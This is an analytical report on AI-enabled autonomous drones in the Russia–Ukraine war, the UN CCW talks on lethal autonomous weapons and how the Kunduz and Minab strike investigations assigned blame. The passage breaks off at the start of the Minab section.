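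Some drones with terminal guidance only follow a target that a pilot has selected, while others find a target themselves. The two kinds may look identical, because the difference can be entirely in the software. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian recognition and steering software that developers can add to many kinds of drone.

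### Drones that follow a pilot's target

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a demonstration of the TFL-1, a drone that dozens of Ukrainian units use. The pilot flew it towards a car that an employee was driving, selected the car and saw a red flash confirming that the drone had locked on. The pilot then let go of the controls, and the drone flew itself to the car. Its computer takes over for about the last 500 metres. The head of the manufacturer's test team said humans select the target.

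The operator of Russia's Molniya, a cheap winged drone made of foam and plywood, normally locks on to a target, and the drone continues the attack if the radio fails. Bondar writes that every mass-produced version has this function, and that Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025. The software follows a moving shape that stands out from the background, without recognising it as a tank or a lorry.

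A commander has substantial grounds to defend such an attack, because a person saw the target on video shortly before impact. At 90 km/h, the last 500 metres take 20 seconds, which leaves little time for a bus to drive into the drone's path. The commander also needs to know what the drone does if it loses its lock on the target after the radio has failed. Software that follows any conspicuous moving shape might switch to the next vehicle on the road, which nobody has selected. Engineers could make the drone crash itself when the lock breaks, though some attacks would then fail. A demonstration with one car does not show whether a drone will switch targets or crash itself.

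Even experts can struggle to tell from video whether a person or a computer steered the final approach. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet attack drone, said a Lancet had hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone. Other reports suggested that AI had become decisive in the Lancet's final approach, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

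### The V2U

The Russian V2U is the best-known drone that reportedly selects its own targets. Ukrainian military intelligence first spotted it at an event in Kazan in September 2024, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The agency published details on 9 June 2025, when Russian forces were using the drone on the Sumy front. It said the V2U's key feature was its ability "to autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, 2025).

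V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, so an operator might have been able to control them. Bondar reports that those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external communication system. If so, nobody could have selected a target for them in flight.

A drone without a radio may select its own targets, or it may simply fly to fixed coordinates. The evidence that the V2U drone selects targets comes from its software and behaviour, and most of it comes from Ukraine. In one reported case in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. If the drones did this by themselves, the officer who launched them could not have guaranteed even which area they would attack. But V2Us recovered the following month still had modems, so an operator may have seen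 the group and redirected the drones, in which case a person selected those targets.

Analysts disagree about how autonomous the V2U is. Bondar concluded in April 2026 that Russia had "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system. In a later paper for CSIS, Bondar and a co-author wrote that no one had fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that the V2U came closest. But the same paper also describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. Differing definitions may explain part of this contradiction. "End-to-end" autonomy includes planning the route and deciding how to strike, which the Pentagon's definition does not require.

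Other assessments have been more cautious. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) wrote that drones with machine-learning functions still needed general guidance from an operator, such as identifying a target. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* suggested that the V2U could fly autonomously, follow GPS or take directions from a pilot. These assessments fit the early V2Us better than the V2Us without modems.

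By September 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Zelensky, was saying that Russia had overtaken Ukraine with the V2U and a new Molniya, and that Ukraine was not yet using such technology on a large scale. The Russian state broadcaster RT reported this in *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (Скубей, 2026), and its experts praised Russia's progress. Both sides have a reason to emphasise Russia's lead, since Ukraine wants help and tighter controls on electronics and Russia wants to look advanced, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

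Beskrestnov also said that Russian software could recognise a soldier by the presence of a weapon. Even if it does this accurately, a soldier trying to surrender may still be carrying a rifle.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times published an investigation in August.

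According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone, a Molniya, to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software would select the final target, such as a propane tank. The drone was one of about six flying together, and none was transmitting radio signals. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone failed to get around a building near the station.

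Bondar called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians. Bondar had already mentioned civilian casualties from Russia's autonomous drones in the April study, so earlier deaths may have gone unrecorded or unconfirmed.

The most important evidence for this account comes from Ukrainian officials, who represent one side in the war. They are the source for what the code showed, including the types of target that the Russians had trained the software to attack. The lack of antennas supports their conclusion that no person made the final choice. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed a small Nvidia computer inside each, and Nvidia confirmed the model. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article.

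The drone apparently hit a building before it reached the petrol station's tanks, where an explosion might have killed more people. If the account is right, better target recognition would not have saved anyone. The earlier decision to target a petrol station in a city most needs defending. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, and whoever programmed the drone could have considered distinction and proportionality before launch.

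### Ukraine's own tests and rules

Ukraine may have used unsupervised drones against people before Russia did. In an interview New Scientist published on 10 June 2026, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a 2024 test of ten quadcopters in "Terminator mode". The drones reportedly cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated it, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

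Kokhanovskyy said of the drone that "everything it sees will be killed". A commander can defend launching such a weapon only by showing that the area contains no civilians, wounded soldiers, surrendering soldiers or anyone else it would be unlawful to attack. A reconnaissance flight might show that no civilians are present, but the commander cannot know from it whether a soldier will surrender during the next half hour.

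The test also left little evidence. Operators later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and one truck, according to Kokhanovskyy's account, reported in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. If each drone hit one target, those hits account for about three of the ten drones. The others may have crashed, missed or hit something the operators did not find.

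UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, reports that the defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stage of an attack. It also reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal describes the rule as a ban on using AI in the final stage. UNITED24's version is more plausible because the ministry has been trying to expand AI guidance for that stage.

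Even that version of the rule is hard to reconcile with recent tests. Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister until that summer, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza reported no known deaths from those attacks. The tests may have an exemption, or the rule may be looser than UNITED24's description of it. Public accounts also do not make clear who may authorise such a test, what error rate the ministry accepts or what records units must keep.

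### Hit rates and mistakes

*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes the most useful published trial. Seven companies took part. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. To pass, a company needed two hits in at most three attempts. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for purchase.

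Because every company faced the same task, the trial is better evidence than a maker's demonstration. In September 2025, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025) reported that Ukrainian AI drones could not reliably hit moving targets, so the result also suggests progress if the trial came later. But three attempts are so few that a drone that hits only half the time would have a 50% chance of passing. The ministry's description also mentions no civilian cars or decoys, so a pass does not show how often the drone would attack the wrong vehicle.

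Official figures from combat have similar gaps:

- The ministry says that successful AI-guided strikes increased tenfold during the year. It gives no starting number, and ten times as many launches could produce the same increase with no improvement in accuracy.
- Fedorov said Ukrainian drones had struck more than 800,000 verified targets since the start of 2026, according to Glavnoe's *Fedorov* (2026). This covers all drones, and counting successes does not reveal how many drones missed or hit the wrong target.
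- In June 2026 Fedorov announced that an interceptor had destroyed a Russian Shahed attack drone with 95% of the process automated, as Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reported. The 95% refers to how much of the work the machine did, not how often it succeeds.

UNITED24 Media reports success rates "as high as 95%" for AI-assisted interceptors, but that figure describes the best results, and the average may be far lower. Interceptors are easier for a commander to answer for than drones that attack targets on the ground, because Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in 2022. An interceptor that selects the wrong target is therefore more likely to hit a Ukrainian drone than an airliner, although wreckage can still fall on people.

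Neither army appears to have published a misidentification rate for any of these drones. Reports of civilian harm come mostly from Ukrainian officials investigating Russian attacks. These officials can investigate Russian attacks more easily than mistakes by their own side, and have more reason to publicise them.

Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is an illusion because operators are under pressure to defer to AI. This is a serious objection to relying on an interceptor operator whose only input is one click. It is weaker for the TFL-1, whose pilot has to find and select a target before the computer takes over.

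### What a commander could vouch for

The table compares three ways of using these drones, assuming that the published descriptions are accurate.

| | Pilot selects the target (TFL-1, ordinary Molniya) | Software selects a target at a programmed site (Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia) | Software searches an area (V2U, Ukraine's 2024 test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target choice | A person saw and selected this target | A person chose the site, and software chose the object | A person chose the types of target, or only the area |
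| Area | The final approach, about 500 metres for the TFL-1 | The site, if the drone navigates correctly | The search area, if the drone stays inside it |
| Time | Usually seconds after the lock | From the last check of the site until impact | From the last check of the area until the drone attacks or runs out of power |
| After the link fails | The drone continues, but may behave unpredictably if it loses its lock | There is no link, so nobody can call it back | There is no link, so nobody can call it back |

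At 90 km/h, the TFL-1 would fly its last 500 metres in 20 seconds, whereas a drone that flies 40 km at 100 km/h is in the air for 24 minutes. In that time, a petrol station that was empty at launch could fill with customers. The commander could send a second drone to watch the station, but without a radio link to the attacking drone, nobody could stop the attack if people arrived.

Commanders could reduce this uncertainty by choosing isolated military sites, such as an ammunition store with no houses nearby. The software's choice between two objects would matter much less there, because the commander would already have good reasons to attack either one. To send the same drone to a city petrol station, a commander would need far better evidence that it navigates and recognises targets reliably, and even that evidence could not make the station a lawful target.

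### Combat as a source of test evidence

Drones used in war face an enemy that adapts, unlike those on a test range, and they make far more flights. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure. In September 2025, Russia was launching Molniya-2s fast enough to make that many flights in about six weeks.

These flights are useful as evidence only if somebody finds out what happened. CSIS describes Russia as "learning from every engagement" with its autonomous systems, which is probably too strong. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot report what it attacked, and Small Wars Journal warns that such attacks may leave few operator logs or video recordings for later review. The Russians could send reconnaissance drones to look at the damage, but those would show what the attacking drone hit more clearly than why it selected that target.

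Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and learns what happened to 60 of them, none of which attacked the wrong target. Any number of the other 40 could have done so, and those 40 probably faced the worst jamming.

In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian investigators may have obtained better records than the Russians who launched the drones, because some drones failed to explode and their computers were unencrypted. Meduza describes terrain images that the Russians had loaded to keep the drone on course, which would show where they meant it to fly. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) describes images that the drone made along the way, which could help investigators see what was in front of it when it selected a target.

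The weapons also change quickly. The V2U no longer had a modem after about four months, so flights from the summer of 2025 are a poor guide to how the autumn version behaved. Kronshtadt, a Russian drone company, offers a system that retrains recognition software with images from a user's own drones. Retraining could help the software handle new camouflage, but each retrained version starts without a combat record. Calibre Defence says computer vision can be unreliable where fighting has changed the terrain, so even unchanged software may perform worse over the same fields a few months later.

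Armies could collect better evidence with drones that return. Ukrainian experts have described a reconnaissance version of the V2U that carries extra batteries instead of a warhead and lands by parachute. A drone like this could run the target-selection software over a real road and record what it would have attacked. Analysts could then count the buses and ambulances among the recorded targets and give the commander an error rate for that road before anyone launched an armed version. These flights would not test the final dive. There is no public sign that either army uses its drones this way.

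## The United Nations draft rules on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with weapons like the drones that Russia and Ukraine have launched without a radio link. Governments have discussed the subject since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 they agreed on a non-binding text. In the last hours of talks, American and Russian diplomats secured the removal of several clauses that would have mattered to a commander.

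### From guiding principles to a draft text

In 2017, states replaced the early informal meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The group adopts its reports by consensus, so any one of the convention's 128 parties can block a sentence.

In 2019 the parties adopted 11 guiding principles. According to CNAS, they agreed that "human responsibility" for decisions to use force "must be retained" and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. A commander therefore cannot blame the software for a wrong attack. The principles are less useful before a launch, because they do not specify how much a commander must know or how tightly to limit the weapon.

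The group's 2023 report, summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, added that states must meet their legal obligations throughout a weapon's life cycle. Later that year the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An "instrument" could be a treaty or a political declaration, so this wording probably made it easier for opponents of a treaty to keep taking part.

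Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, turned governments' proposals into a "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains the wording states had provisionally agreed on by then. The group officially adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, but delegates finished in the early hours of 5 September, after In den Bosch proposed that they "stop the clock" on the evening of the 4th.

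According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the Washington Post later reported that on the last day the United States and Russia forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. 谭's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), written for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, relays that the UN cameras were off and outside observers had left. It adds that each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers and that smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

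The Post relied on three unnamed people and on documents it had seen. Austria's public complaint the following week supports their account. The Austrian delegate regretted that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists other deletions, including all references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

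### Which weapons the text covers

The adopted definition covers a combination of weapons and other technology, "operating together", that can identify, select and attack a target with loss of life and without its operator's intervention. Before the group adopted the report, in den Bosch explained that states meant the definition to depend on what a weapon can do, regardless of its main purpose, according to a United Nations transcript. Anduril's Altius drones would apparently count even if an operator approved every attack.

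In den Bosch also explained the phrase "specific group of targets". A weapon can fall outside the definition if the people planning the attack have picked out a particular formation for it to attack, but the definition applies if they give the weapon a class of targets and let it find examples. The Pentagon makes almost the same distinction. Petrel, the hypothetical naval drone that hunts one class of missile boat, would be an autonomous weapon under both definitions.

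It is less clear which components the definition covers. Earlier drafts covered only those "functionally integrated" with a weapon. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that the new wording, "operating together", is looser. A sensor or a headquarters program might become part of an autonomous weapon just because it can feed data to one, and might then need a weapons review. In den Bosch said the new wording meant the same as the old. CSIS has proposed that the Pentagon treat targeting software as part of a weapon, and the UN definition may unintentionally do the same.

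### Limits on targets, time and area

The December draft prohibits states from using an autonomous weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects in the circumstances of use. It says that, to control these effects, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of attacks the weapon can carry out on its own. The same factors determined the risk that the anti-ship Tomahawk would attack the wrong target. The draft gives no figures for these limits, so very loose ones would comply, as they would under the Pentagon's directive.

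Another clause would confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, wants that term to mean objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. An army may lawfully attack the bus while it is carrying them, but the bus may be carrying its ordinary passengers again by the time an autonomous weapon reaches it. A missile boat does not return to civilian use like this. The draft final report that in den Bosch circulated in July 2026 no longer contained the restriction.

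Under the December draft, a weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human, for example by learning during the flight. It is unclear whether this would forbid the "go for broke" tactic that Kish and colleagues calculated, in which a munition accepts more doubtful targets as its search nears its end, because an engineer could argue that people had authorised the change in advance. After the group adopted its report in September, France listed limits on such changes among the elements still missing.

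The deactivation clause is the most important one for a weapon out of contact. It provides that states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "or" means that a weapon people cannot deactivate may still comply if it can disable or destroy itself.

Most of these measures use the word "should". The prohibitions are firmer, but even there Türkiye recorded a reservation. Its delegate said that "must" in the final text referred only to obligations a state already had, and that nothing in the text required constant direct human control.

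### Testing, training and records

Under the December draft, states should test and evaluate a weapon before deployment, including with realistic simulations of its use. They should also train commanders and operators in what the weapon can and cannot do in the expected conditions, and take steps against automation bias. Patriot crews in 2003 lacked much of that training, so the training clause addresses a real cause of accidents.

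The draft is much less demanding as a standard of evidence. It does not mention a number of trials, a maximum error rate or an independent tester. A navy that ran 30 simulated flights without a failure could say it had tested the weapon, although that result is compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. The word "realistic" was also in dispute. In the last week of talks, according to another United Nations transcript, one delegation asked states to put it back before "simulations", arguing that realistic simulations inform the judgment of the people using the weapon.

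The July draft went further and required a weapon's functions to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Some delegations worried about these words because engineers give them separate technical meanings. For instance, explaining why a neural network classified one image as a missile boat is different from measuring how often it is right, and often harder. States cut all four requirements, although they could have kept predictability and reliability, which testers can estimate, and left explainability for later. In den Bosch pointed out that the adopted text still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances.

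The traceability clause came closest to requiring records, since it concerned whether someone can reconstruct how a weapon reached a result. The December draft has no clause on logs. It does require states to have effective ways of investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the law of war, and of acting on the findings. Such incidents will be hard to investigate if the weapon destroyed itself in the attack and nobody was required to save its settings. The duty also excludes near misses and malfunctions that break no law, though other units would learn the most about a fault from these.

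States also did not settle what happens after a software update. The December draft called for a legal review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon finds and attacks targets. In September the United States said the group needed more time to decide when and how states should review modifications.

### Whether Petrel would pass

Suppose engineers have programmed Petrel to crash into the water when it reaches a limit, and the Navy sends it to search its box of open sea while the enemy jams the radio.

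| Measure in the December draft | Petrel's mission | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks | One class of missile boat, 40 minutes, 20 by 15 nautical miles, one attack per drone | Pass |
| Military objects only | Missile boats are military by nature | Pass |
| No significant change to the mission without a human | The software stays the same during the flight | Pass |
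| Deactivation or self-destruction | Nobody can reach the drone, but it crashes itself | Pass, if it can detect the limits without satellite navigation |
| Effects that people can anticipate and limit | About a 3% risk of attacking the wrong vessel in a full search | Probably a pass |
| Testing and training | Depends on the Navy's programme | Easy to pass on paper |

Petrel would probably pass, even though no one could stop it. In a busy strait, where the risk in a full search rises to 26%, it is doubtful that Petrel would meet the fifth line. A lawyer challenging that launch would have to argue from the general rule, because the draft has no threshold that 26% would exceed.

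Launching 50 drones is a harder case because each drone carries out one attack, but the draft refers to the scale of "the operation". Even in open sea, the chance of at least one wrong attack across all 50 is about 78%. A careful reader would count the whole launch as the operation, but the wording does not require this.

One of the deleted clauses, on human review of AI-selected targets, might have changed the answer, depending on what "review" meant. If a person had to look at each boat before the attack, Petrel would violate the clause whenever it attacked without radio contact. It would comply if a person only had to review the list of target types before launch. An American lawyer had an obvious reason to object to the stricter reading, since it would rule out any weapon designed to choose its targets while its communications were jammed.

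Other weapons would do worse under the draft rules. According to their developer, the drones in Ukraine's 2024 test would kill anyone they saw, so they had no real limit on types of target. But the draft does not forbid autonomous attacks on people. A version that recognised armed soldiers, flew for ten minutes and then crashed might therefore meet the draft's list of measures, although the ICRC's proposals would forbid that weapon.

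### What governments and campaigners want

*Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic United Nations transcript, records the positions governments took a week after the group adopted its report. Russia's delegate said that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance, but wants each state to decide its form. It also claims that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war. That might be true of some, but neither Russia nor Ukraine appears to have published the error rates that would support the claim.

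The United States also regards existing law as sufficient. Its delegate wanted the group to spend several more years clarifying how that law applies, through more sessions, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges of national practice. The subjects are technical enough to justify this work, but it would also delay any treaty. Xinhua reported that some of the deleted clauses resembled the Pentagon's 2023 directive. The United States may be more comfortable with such rules as policy because a president can order a rewrite, as happened in June 2026.

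In a short statement, China supported developing rules for new technologies within the convention, by consensus. In 2018 it had proposed a very narrow definition, which counted a weapon as autonomous only if it was lethal, acted without human control throughout its task, was impossible to stop once started, had indiscriminate effects and could evolve by learning. A ban on such weapons would not cover Petrel, because its software does not learn and it attacks only one class of boat.

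India called the September text a "strong and carefully balanced foundation", but asked for further discussion rather than treaty negotiations. Its reasons were that the technology is changing quickly, states face different threats, and rules should not stigmatise the technology or impede legitimate research. It also opposes any parallel set of rules outside the convention.

Support for negotiations has grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil said, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft was ready to negotiate. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 countries in favor of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. Austria argued that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way, and that another round of discussion would resolve nothing. Switzerland was open to a mix of binding and non-binding rules. Panama suggested that if governments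 would not negotiate, the group should meet for at most five days a year, since it would only repeat itself.

The ICRC wants a treaty on autonomous weapons with two limits that go beyond present law. One would restrict their targets to objects that are military by nature. The other would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. The organisation finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire these weapons.

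Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control. It welcomed the clauses on training because users need to understand a weapon to control it. Its *Box IV* (2026) called for the draft's measures on reviews, testing and training to become legal requirements. Commanders could then insist on seeing test results to which the law entitled them. The coalition's argument about control goes too far if it means supervision during the attack, because a government can hold someone responsible for launching a weapon that nobody can stop, provided it can establish what that person knew.

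### What the November conference decided

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November for a review conference, which they hold about every five years. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to finish within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's report.

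Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed over the last two days. By Thursday evening, delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which show that someone disagrees with the text. On Friday afternoon, the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to define. At about two on Saturday morning, the text offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

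The conference therefore decided only that states should "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States may later turn this instrument into a binding protocol, but any party, including Russia and the United States, can block this. Løvold's newsletter and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) favour a treaty and blame both countries for the outcome. The details of the final night mostly concern Russian objections, so there is less evidence about the American role.

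No state has a veto in the General Assembly. Governments held consultations in New York in May 2025 under Assembly resolution 79/62. In den Bosch prepared a briefing for them, the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted by 156 to five for a resolution urging the expert group to complete its text with a view to negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against. Such resolutions are not binding, and the Assembly had not opened treaty negotiations of its own when the Geneva conference ended a year later.

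UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a treaty by 2026, according to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. After the conference, that deadline could no longer be met. Supporters can try to negotiate a treaty in the Assembly or in a separate conference of willing states. Panama had also suggested using Article 8 of the convention, which lets parties propose new protocols.

### Whether existing law is enough

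The case for relying on existing law is strongest when a commander has clearly broken it. If Ukrainian investigators are right about the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, someone programmed it to attack a petrol station in a city. The law already forbids attacks on civilian objects, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would have banned an attack that was already illegal, and Russia would not have signed the treaty.

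Much of the UN text also restates existing law. States must not attack civilians with an autonomous weapon and must obey the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, just as they already must with a rifle. Putting these rules in a protocol would change little for a commander.

But one existing rule fits these weapons badly. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. This rule works only if someone can notice the mistake and still act on it, which nobody can do once Petrel has lost contact. Russia and the United States could answer that the commander must then take more care before launch, and a conscientious commander would. But the law does not specify how much more, so another commander could send the same drone into a strait on much weaker evidence and also claim to have complied.

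A binding version of the December draft would only partly solve this, because the draft has no figures either. Leaving them out may have been wise, because a 40-minute search can be safe in mid-ocean but reckless near a port, and any single limit for all weapons would be too strict for some and too loose for others.

The case for new law is more convincing for rules that do not depend on a forecast. Under a ban on autonomous attacks on people, a restriction to targets that are military by nature, or a duty to preserve the weapon's settings, a commander would know before launch what is forbidden or required. Investigators could check compliance from the orders and the target library.

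Under such rules, Deveraux's ambush of a supply route would become unlawful if the drones attacked civilian lorries carrying ammunition, even though crewed aircraft could still lawfully attack them. An army without aircraft overhead would lose a useful option. The ICRC accepts that loss because a lorry's use can change in an hour and a drone out of contact cannot be updated.

The rules would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors could not tell from the outside whether a drone picks its own targets, and the states most likely to use these weapons may stay out. Campaigners often point to the 1997 landmine treaty, which governments negotiated outside the CCW after talks there failed to produce a ban. Neither Russia nor the United States has joined, and in 2025 five of Russia's neighbours, fearing an attack, gave notice that they would leave. Those five might find a treaty on autonomous weapons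 easier to keep, depending on what it banned. Petrel would satisfy both of the ICRC's proposed limits, so a navy could accept those limits and still have a drone that works through jamming.

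## Investigations of the Kunduz and Minab strikes

The UN draft would require states to investigate attacks that may have broken the law of war, but it would not require weapons to keep logs. Two strikes show how much investigations depend on such records. In October 2015 a US aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and in February 2026 a missile that was almost certainly American hit a school in Minab, Iran. There is no public evidence that either attack involved an autonomous weapon, but in both cases people relied on faulty equipment or bad information, and the military had to decide who was to blame.

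### The attack on the Kunduz hospital

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) ran the hospital. The Taliban had captured Kunduz on 28 September 2015, and American special forces were helping Afghan troops retake it. The official account is *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (Hickman, 2016), by the American general who led the inquiry.

On the night of 2 October, Afghan special forces planned to raid an intelligence service building that they believed the Taliban held. An American AC-130 gunship, an aircraft that circles its target while firing, flew to Kunduz to support the troops there. It took off 69 minutes early, so the crew missed their briefing and had no map of protected sites. A headquarters emailed them one, but the aircraft's data link failed. Nobody checked that the email had arrived, and nobody gave the crew the information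 by radio.

The crew circled farther from the city to avoid a threat from the ground, and their sensors were less accurate at that distance. When they entered the coordinates of the intelligence building, they saw an empty field. They found a large compound, the hospital, about 300 metres away. A controller on the ground, who directed air strikes for the special forces commander, told them within 15 seconds that it was the right place. Neither the controller nor the commander could see the compound, and both relied on what Afghan forces told them.

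The crew nearly discovered the mistake. Once the aircraft was directly over the city, a sensor operator re-entered the coordinates and saw the correct building. The navigator answered "Copy" but never told the controller that the coordinates now pointed to a different building, and instead asked for a fuller description. The controller described a compound with an arch-shaped gate on its north side. The hospital had a covered gate on the north side, while the intelligence building's vehicle gate was on the south, so the crew trusted the description over the coordinates.

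The crew watched the Kunduz hospital for 68 minutes and saw no hostile act. One minute before firing, a crew member radioed the target's coordinates to a headquarters, where staff could have compared them with the no-strike list, the military's database of protected places. The hospital had been on that list for almost a year, and at least 35 people had received its location by email. Nobody at the headquarters acknowledged the coordinates or plotted them.

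The crew opened fire at 2:08 a.m. and fired 211 rounds. MSF staff began calling American officers at 2:19. One headquarters asked the crew what they were shooting at, but did not tell them to stop while it checked. The firing continued for 19 minutes after the first call, until 2:38, even though the crew's voice radio was working throughout.

Hickman counted at least 30 dead and 37 wounded. MSF later raised the number of dead to 42, a figure US Central Command had not independently verified, according to its *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*.

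### Why nobody was prosecuted

Hickman concluded that the special forces commander had "willfully violated" the rules of engagement. The commander had authority to defend his own troops and certain partners, but had ordered an attack to clear the way for the Afghan raid. The report also found that neither he nor the aircraft's commander had distinguished between combatants and civilians, and that both had a duty to know that the compound was protected.

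CENTCOM (2016) said that the conduct of 16 people, including a general, warranted possible discipline. Senior officers removed or suspended people from command, issued reprimands, ordered retraining and had boards review whether three of the aircrew should keep flying. No one was court-martialed, as Eckel (2016) reported in *Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime; 16 soldiers disciplined*.

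Central Command's reasons were that the errors were unintentional and that equipment failures had contributed. It accepted that some people had broken the law of war, but said that the term "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts. This is consistent with Hickman's finding only if "intentional" means intending to hit a hospital or civilians. The commander intentionally ordered an attack he had no authority to order, but he did not know the building was a hospital.

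Texas Public Radio (2016) reported that Doctors Without Borders (MSF) had argued that the Kunduz attack was a war crime. MSF also disputed some of the facts. Its own inquiry put the length of the attack at about an hour, whereas the aircraft's recordings show 30 minutes. The Defense Department rejected calls for an independent investigation. MSF said that it received a two-hour briefing the day before the report came out, that it saw the report only on publication, almost seven months after the attack, and that many of its questions were still unanswered.

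The demand for independence was reasonable, because General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, appointed the investigators and then decided which of their findings to approve. He rejected some of the general findings and replaced the recommendations, saying that the rejected material did not concern the "proximate cause" of the strike. His headquarters was among those that had received the hospital's location. In the inquiry's favour, its three generals came from outside Afghanistan, interviewed more than 65 witnesses and criticised several levels of command.

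### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. UN investigators said the strike killed at least 156 people, mostly children, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

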